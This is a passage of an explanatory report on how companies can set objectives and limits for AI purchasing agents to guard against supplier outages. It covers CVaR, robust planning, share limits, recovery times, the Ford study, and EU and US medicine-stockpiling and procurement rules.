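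| Combine the model with a formula | Stock that is too low or too high | Better average scores than either alone on 1,320 simulated problems | A formula with the last word orders too little when shipments disappear |
| Cap spending | Panic orders and the worst shortage gaming | Average cost down 22% and worst run down 45% in the Beer Game | Blocks justified large orders and stockpiling before a known closure |
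| Smooth orders | Order swings | Mathematical results, worked cost examples and use by large companies | The buyer holds more stock and recovers more slowly |
| Share customer demand | Swings caused by forecasting from inflated orders | Costs down 7% to 38% in the Beer Game | Firms must reveal sales; extra data can make some agents worse |
| Approve every order | Agent errors and missed disruptions | Score up from 0.482 to 0.534 in a classroom experiment | Staff time, delay and unhelpful changes |
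| Approve unusual orders only | Panic orders and sudden stops in ordering | Indirect: large human adjustments improved forecasts at four companies | Queues in a crisis; misses errors that look ordinary |

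## Objectives and limits for agents that choose suppliers

An agent can order steadily and still buy everything from one supplier. In the earlier example this was the cheapest choice, because relying on A costs the firm an expected $96,000 a year in outages, while splitting the order with B adds $150,000 to the price. A company that wants a different result has to change the agent's objective or limit its choice of suppliers.

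### Giving weight to the worst years

To an agent that minimises expected cost, a 5% chance of losing $1.92 million is the same as a certain loss of $96,000. A firm that might not survive the larger loss can add conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst given share of cases. The agent then minimises

price paid + expected shortage loss + *w* × CVaR of the shortage loss

where the firm chooses the weight *w*. The table uses the worst 5% of years and assumes that either supplier can cover for the other. It also makes the pessimistic assumption that if both have an outage in the same year, a 1 in 400 chance, they are down in the same eight weeks.

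| | Everything from A | Half from A, half from B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price per year | $0 | $150,000 |
| Expected shortage loss | $96,000 | $4,800 |
| CVaR of the shortage loss, worst 5% | $1,920,000 | $96,000 |

If the firm relies on A, the worst 5% of years are the years with an outage, so the CVaR is the full loss. If it splits the order, only one in twenty of the worst 5% of years brings a shortage. Splitting adds $58,800 to the sum of the first two rows and subtracts $1,824,000 from the third, so the agent splits once *w* exceeds 58,800 ÷ 1,824,000, or about 0.032. If B has no spare capacity, splitting only halves the loss from a single outage, and *w* has to exceed about 0.16.

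A percentile target would not make the agent add a second supplier here. Some firms, for example, limit their value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed in no more than one year in twenty. If the agent buys only from supplier A, 95% of years have no outage, so value at risk is zero and the agent could meet any such limit.

CVaR is easy to add to planning software. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that a program can find it by choosing a threshold *t* to minimise

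*t* + (average excess of the loss over *t*) ÷ 0.05

where years with losses below *t* count as zero excess. If the rest of the purchasing problem is linear, it stays linear.

The probabilities are harder to get right. If A's and B's outage risk is 2% a year instead of 5%, the weight needed to make the agent split rises from 0.032 to about 0.15. If the agent estimates the risk from five years in which A had no outage, its estimates of expected loss and CVaR are both zero, and no weight will make it split. CVaR makes an agent more careful only about disasters that appear in its data.

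### Planning without probabilities

Robust optimisation does not need probabilities. The company lists the disruptions it wants to withstand, and the agent chooses the plan that costs least in the worst of them. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the planner limit how many things going wrong at once the plan must withstand, since a plan that withstands everything is usually too expensive.

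Suppose the list includes an eight-week closure of any one supplier. Buying only from A could then cost $1.92 million, while splitting costs $150,000 whatever happens, so the agent splits. But it would also split if B charged $3.80 more per unit than A. The firm would then pay $1.9 million every year to avoid a $1.92 million loss that occurs about once in twenty years. On expected cost, splitting is worthwhile only if B's premium is less than 19 cents per unit.

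Planning for a worse scenario can also remove protection. If the list of scenarios includes both suppliers closing together, splitting orders between them no longer improves the worst case, and the agent goes back to buying only from A because it is cheaper.

If a company can put a range on the risk, a better option is for the agent to plan for the top of that range. Suppose the company believes that each supplier's risk of an outage is between 2% and 10%. At 10%, relying on A has an expected cost of $192,000, compared with about $169,000 for splitting orders between A and B, so the agent splits them. But it would refuse to pay B a premium of more than about 35 cents.

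A share limit is simpler still. The company forbids the agent to give any supplier more than, say, 70% of the purchases of a part. This requires no estimate of risk, and ordinary software can block any order that breaks the limit. In the example, a 90% limit costs $30,000 a year, a 70% limit costs $90,000 and a 50% limit costs $150,000.

However, a share limit guarantees B some orders but doesn't ensure that B can replace A. Under a 90% limit, B normally makes 2,000 units a week and would have to make 20,000 during an outage. If B can't increase production, the limit reduces the shortage by only a tenth. Limits are also expensive to apply to every part. If testing and approving a second supplier costs $20,000 a part, a company with 5,000 single-sourced parts would spend $100 million up front.

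### Time to recover and time to survive

To decide which parts need protection, a company can compare two lengths of time. A site's time to recover is how long it needs to resume supply after a failure. The time to survive is how long the rest of the chain can meet demand without it. For a single part,

time to survive = stock ÷ (weekly use − weekly supply from elsewhere)

The company in the example uses 20,000 units a week and has a safety stock of about 13,000. If it buys only from A, its time to survive is under five days, while A needs eight weeks to recover. The company can instruct the agent to minimise cost subject to the constraint that the time to survive exceeds the time to recover for every critical site. A site is critical if its loss would stop more production than the company is willing to lose.

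The agent can then look for the cheapest way to meet the constraint. Eight weeks of stock would cost $160,000 a year and splitting the order $150,000. Suppose B will also reserve enough capacity in return for a tenth of the order, and needs three weeks to expand. The firm pays $30,000 in higher prices and $54,000 a year to hold the 54,000 units that cover those three weeks. The total of $84,000 is less than the $96,000 expected loss from doing nothing, so even a pure cost minimiser would have chosen this plan if it had been among its options.

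A company can calculate its time to survive mostly from its own records. Times to recover have to come from suppliers, who may be too optimistic about their own factories or unwilling to worry a customer. It therefore makes sense to start with the time to survive, and check recovery times carefully only where it is short.

David Simchi-Levi, who later worked on the Beer Game agents, developed this approach with Ford. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and Wei (2014) describe it in *From Superstorms to Factory Fires*. Their model removes one supplier site for its full time to recover, works out how Ford could best use its remaining stock, other suppliers and production capacity, and records the profit or output still lost. It repeats this for every site and ranks the sites by the damage. The company doesn't have to estimate the chance of a fire or flood until it knows which sites would do the most damage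 if lost.

In a model of Ford's supply chain, a shutdown at about three-fifths of its direct suppliers' sites would not have reduced Ford's profits, while a shutdown at about 2% of the sites could have caused major losses. Ford spent relatively little at many of the most damaging sites, and its risk managers had not previously identified them as dangerous. These results fit the real disruptions involving Aisin's valves and Nexperia's chips.

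Companies tend to give agents their low-value purchases, assuming that mistakes there will do little harm. Levelpath's respondents, for instance, were most willing to let an agent act alone when a purchase was under a set dollar amount. A dollar threshold is a sensible way to limit overspending or fraud, but it does little to limit the damage from a missing part, because a $5,000 order for brake chips can matter more than a $5 million order for office furniture. A company could instead let agents act alone only on parts for which the time to survive comfortably exceeds the time to recover.

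Keeping a buffer stock of cheap parts costs little. If the part in the example cost one cent instead of $10, eight weeks of stock would cost $1,600 to buy and, at the same 10% rate, $160 a year to hold. A cost-minimising agent would hold it without a special constraint, as long as its objective included the $12 that each missing part costs the firm. The more likely mistake is to give the agent only the part's price.

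### Which protection covers which failure

| Protection | A fails alone | A source shared by A and B fails | The outage lasts longer than planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share limit, with no spare capacity at B | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
| Reserved capacity at B | Covered once B has expanded | Not covered | Covered |
| Stock of finished parts | Covered | Covered | Covered until the stock runs out |
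| Map of sub-suppliers | Not covered by the map itself | Shows the risk in advance | Not covered by the map itself |

The choice between stock and a second supplier depends mostly on how long outages last. Tomlin compared suppliers that are out of action for the same share of the time and found that a more reliable second supplier becomes a better choice than stock as outages get longer and rarer. In the example, covering an outage with stock costs $20,000 a year for each week the outage lasts, while splitting the order costs $150,000 however long it lasts. Stock is therefore cheaper for outages of up to seven and a half weeks. Covering a six-month closure with stock would cost more than $500,000 a year.

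Tomlin found that a risk-averse firm may do best by both holding stock and using a second supplier, even when a firm that cares only about average cost would choose just one of these. Adding CVaR to an agent's objective could therefore change both the kind and the amount of protection it buys.

In Tomlin's model, the best plan often includes buying from the second supplier only during an outage, if that supplier can raise its output. A company can pay a reservation fee for this option. In the example, B's promise to cover an outage at A would be worth just under $90,000 a year to the firm. But A's other customers will need B in the same weeks. If B has promised the same 20,000 units a week to four firms like this one, each will get a quarter of what it needs. An agent that compares reservation offers on price will probably prefer a supplier that sells the same capacity to several buyers,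 since that supplier can charge less. The contract should therefore specify whether the capacity is exclusive, and the buyer needs some way to check that the supplier complies.

### Meeting a share limit on paper

Suppose the firm limits every supplier to half of its purchases, and a third supplier, C, offers the part at $10.05. C buys its resin from the same chemical plant as A, while B has its own source. Splitting purchases between A and C adds $25,000 a year to the firm's costs, compared with $150,000 for A and B, so the agent picks A and C. This choice obeys the limit but leaves the firm exposed to a fire at the chemical plant. C might even be a trading company that resells A's parts, in which case the second supplier adds no protection.

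An agent can choose two suppliers that depend on the same source without being deceptive. The cheapest suppliers of a part are often cheap for the same reason, such as a low-cost source of the main material, so a search for the two lowest prices will tend to find two that share a source. A human buyer might make the same choice, though one who had visited a supplier's factory might know where its material came from.

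A better limit applies to sources as well as suppliers. For every site further up the chain, the company adds together the shares of all the suppliers that depend on it:

total share of suppliers that depend on the site ≤ limit

Buying only from A and C would make 100% of the purchases depend on the resin plant, so under a 50% limit the agent has to include B. The company needs a map of sub-suppliers to apply the limit, but many suppliers treat their sources as confidential. It could assume that any supplier that won't disclose its source shares one with A. C would then gain orders by disclosing a separate source and lose nothing by admitting a shared one, although the company would still have to check C's claim.

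The same problem affects CVaR. An agent that assumes A and C fail independently will calculate a low CVaR for a plan that can lose everything in one fire.

### Losses that one firm has no reason to prevent

None of these objectives includes the $20 that other firms lose for each missing unit unless the company adds it. If the buyer relies on A, those firms have an expected loss of $160,000 a year, so they would gain by paying the extra $54,000 or so that splitting costs the buyer. But if there are twenty of them with equal losses, each has to contribute about $2,700 to avoid an expected loss of $8,000, and each would prefer the other nineteen to pay.

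A large customer can solve this by writing penalties or stock requirements into its contracts. Governments have begun to change how buyers choose suppliers when no customer is large enough to do this, or when the people who suffer are patients.

### Europe's rules for buying medicines

The EU's Critical Medicines Act is the clearest attempt to replace lowest price as the buying criterion. It covers medicines whose shortage could seriously harm patients. The agreed text, published in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), refers to a list of 276 such medicines that EU and national agencies drew up in 2024. Like the US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 report, the text links shortages partly to low profits on older medicines. Low prices may not be the immediate cause of most shortages. More than half of reported shortages come from manufacturing problems,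 according to the European Parliament's *Critical medicines*.

Parliament adopted the Act on 25 November 2026 by 592 votes to 35, with 30 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, must also adopt it. Their representatives endorsed the text in June, and Cuatrecasas, in *European Critical Medicines Act*, expected it to be published towards the end of 2026.

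The buying rules will apply only to tenders that begin after the EU publishes a list of critical medicines under a separate pharmaceutical reform. That reform enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). No hospital has therefore had to follow the rules yet, and there is no evidence of their effect. The first official evaluation is due five years after they start to apply.

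Under the agreed text, public buyers of critical medicines must set requirements that make supply more resilient. These must reward reliable suppliers and support a choice of sources for the active substance, the ingredient that gives a medicine its effect. The sourcing requirement goes further than a share limit, since two brands of an antibiotic may contain the same ingredient from the same factory. Buyers may also ask for stock or timely delivery. They can put the requirements into the rules on who may bid, the product specification, the scoring of bids or the terms of the contract.

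Stricter rules apply if an official evaluation finds that the EU depends heavily on one or a few outside countries for a medicine. The buyer must then favour medicines made in the EU from active substances made there. It can reserve at least half of the total volume for them, or give bids extra points in proportion to the share made in the EU.

The number of points given for European production can decide which bid wins. Suppose an imported medicine costs €1.00 a pack and a European one €1.15. A hospital scores bids out of 100, with some points for European production and the rest for price. The cheapest bid gets all the price points, and the others get proportionally fewer. If European production is worth 5 points, the imported medicine wins by 95 to about 88. The European one wins only if European production is worth at least 12 points. The text requires a weighting that works but gives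 no number, so each buyer will have to choose one, whether a person or an agent scores the bids.

The Council of the European Union's *Critical medicines act* says that, in an earlier version of the policy, governments wanted resilience criteria to take precedence over price. The procurement article in the agreed text does not include this ranking. For medicines outside the stricter group, a hospital could write its requirements into the contract and then accept the cheapest bidder that agrees to them.

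Buyers can also claim exceptions, for example when only one company can supply the medicine, when no suitable bids arrived in the past two years, or when the cost would be disproportionate. A buyer may presume the cost is disproportionate if a bid exceeds a budget the buyer set beforehand. A hospital that sets its budget at last year's lowest price could therefore often escape the rules. It has to record its reasons in writing, and others can challenge them.

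A buyer that favours European production can still depend on a single supplier, which is dangerous wherever that supplier is, according to the text itself. American hospitals relied on a domestic plant for intravenous fluids, and a hurricane closed it. If a European buyer reserves half of its volume for the only European factory and buys the rest abroad, it gains some protection. If it favours that factory so strongly that foreign suppliers stop bidding, it becomes dependent on that factory instead. The preference also covers only the medicine and its active substance, so a European ingredient maker could still buy its raw materials from a single plant in Asia.

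The official evaluations may be as useful as the preference for European factories. They combine data on all EU medicines that share an active substance, form and route of administration, to find out whether those medicines depend on a few countries or sites. A hospital or its agent could not work this out from suppliers' quotations. The evaluations start to apply on 23 December, along with compulsory shortage prevention plans for prescription medicines, Europa Press reports.

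### Medicine stockpiles in Europe and America

Some EU countries require companies to hold reserve stocks of medicines, and this can cause shortages in other countries. If every country told its suppliers to build up two months of extra stock within a year, the suppliers would have to make or import about 17% more medicine that year. Countries that required less, or acted later, could run short. The stocks would be useful afterwards, but governments would in effect be hoarding while the stocks were built.

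Under the agreed text, governments must keep such requirements proportionate, avoid harming other countries and have companies use the oldest stock first to limit waste. During a shortage, an EU steering group can recommend that governments suspend the requirements so that companies can send medicine where patients need it. Medicines for Europe's *Parliament makes the Critical Medicines Act meaningful* (2026), a statement by the generic drug industry, supports compulsory security measures in public buying but warns against waste in oversized national stockpiles. EFPIA, which represents research-based drug companies, wants stock obligations only for medicines where a shortage is demonstrably likely. Both groups' members would bear some of the cost of holding stock, but Tomlin's results give some support to selective obligations, since stock is an expensive way to prepare for long, rare closures.

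The United States has tried paying hospitals to keep stock instead of requiring them to. Under a rule that took effect in October 2024, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays independent hospitals with no more than 100 beds to keep a six-month supply of essential medicines. A hospital can store the medicine itself or pay a distributor or manufacturer to do so. Medicare contributes to the cost of holding the stock, not the price of the medicine. To avoid making existing shortages worse, the rule doesn't pay hospitals to start stockpiling medicines that are already scarce.

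In principle, such a payment can lead a cost-minimising agent to hold outage stock when it would otherwise hold none. In the earlier example, holding a unit costs the firm $1 a year and saves it an expected 60 cents, so any subsidy above 40 cents would change its decision. There is little evidence that the American payment has reduced shortages, and a scheme limited to small hospitals could hardly have a large national effect. The scheme might still protect patients at those hospitals, and researchers could test this by comparing hospitals just below and just above the 100-bed limit.

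In August 2025 President Trump ordered the government to fill a national reserve of active drug ingredients, which are generally cheaper than finished medicines and keep for longer. The reserve would help if a foreign ingredient factory closed, but it would not have helped much after Hurricane Helene, when hospitals lost supplies from a plant that made bags of sterile fluid from ordinary water, salt and sugar.

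### Whether AI law covers purchasing agents

No AI law in the EU or the United States appears to specify how a purchasing agent should weigh the risk of a shortage. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety systems for critical infrastructure. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, which would apply to software that negotiates with a supplier's sales staff. The supplier would still not know whether the software was designed to consider anything besides price.

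Rules on buying medicines could affect agents more than AI law does. The Critical Medicines Act applies to public tenders whether a person or a program evaluates the bids. A hospital that used an agent would have to build the resilience requirements into the agent's objective or constraints, and keep a written record of any exception. No comparable rule covers most private purchases, including nearly all purchases of car parts.

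### The case against mandates

Governments that require protection everywhere would waste a lot of money. In the example, splitting the order leaves the firms together $106,000 a year better off if a missing unit costs others $20, but about $54,000 worse off if it costs them nothing. Making every firm split every purchase would therefore do more good than harm only if at least a third of the parts were ones whose shortage costs others $20 a unit. At Ford, most supplier sites could close without any loss of profit, so a rule limited to critical sites might well pass this test when a general rule would not.

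Splitting purchases can also sacrifice economies of scale. Suppose a sterile factory has fixed costs of $2 million a year and can produce the one million bags a region needs annually. Adding a second such factory raises the average cost by $2 a bag. Protecting patients may be worth that price, but stockpiles or an import agreement might protect them for less.

The cost of Europe's new rules is very uncertain. PharmaSource's *EU Critical Medicines Act* reports industry estimates that prices of critical medicines could rise by 20% to 40% because of higher European wages and building costs, extra capacity and money tied up in stock. It doesn't say who made the estimates or how. Drug companies have a reason to give high numbers, although they are right that someone has to pay. The rules' exception for disproportionate costs would limit the increase but weaken protection.

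Reserved capacity is also idle nearly all the time. In the example, A is out of action for an average of 0.8% of the year, so a production line that B kept only for those outages would be idle for the other 99.2%. Buyers of unrelated products could share one line if the machines were flexible enough, since their suppliers would rarely fail at the same time. Toyota's suppliers were able to switch their machines to making brake valves in 1997, but sharing is harder to arrange for computer chips or sterile medicines.
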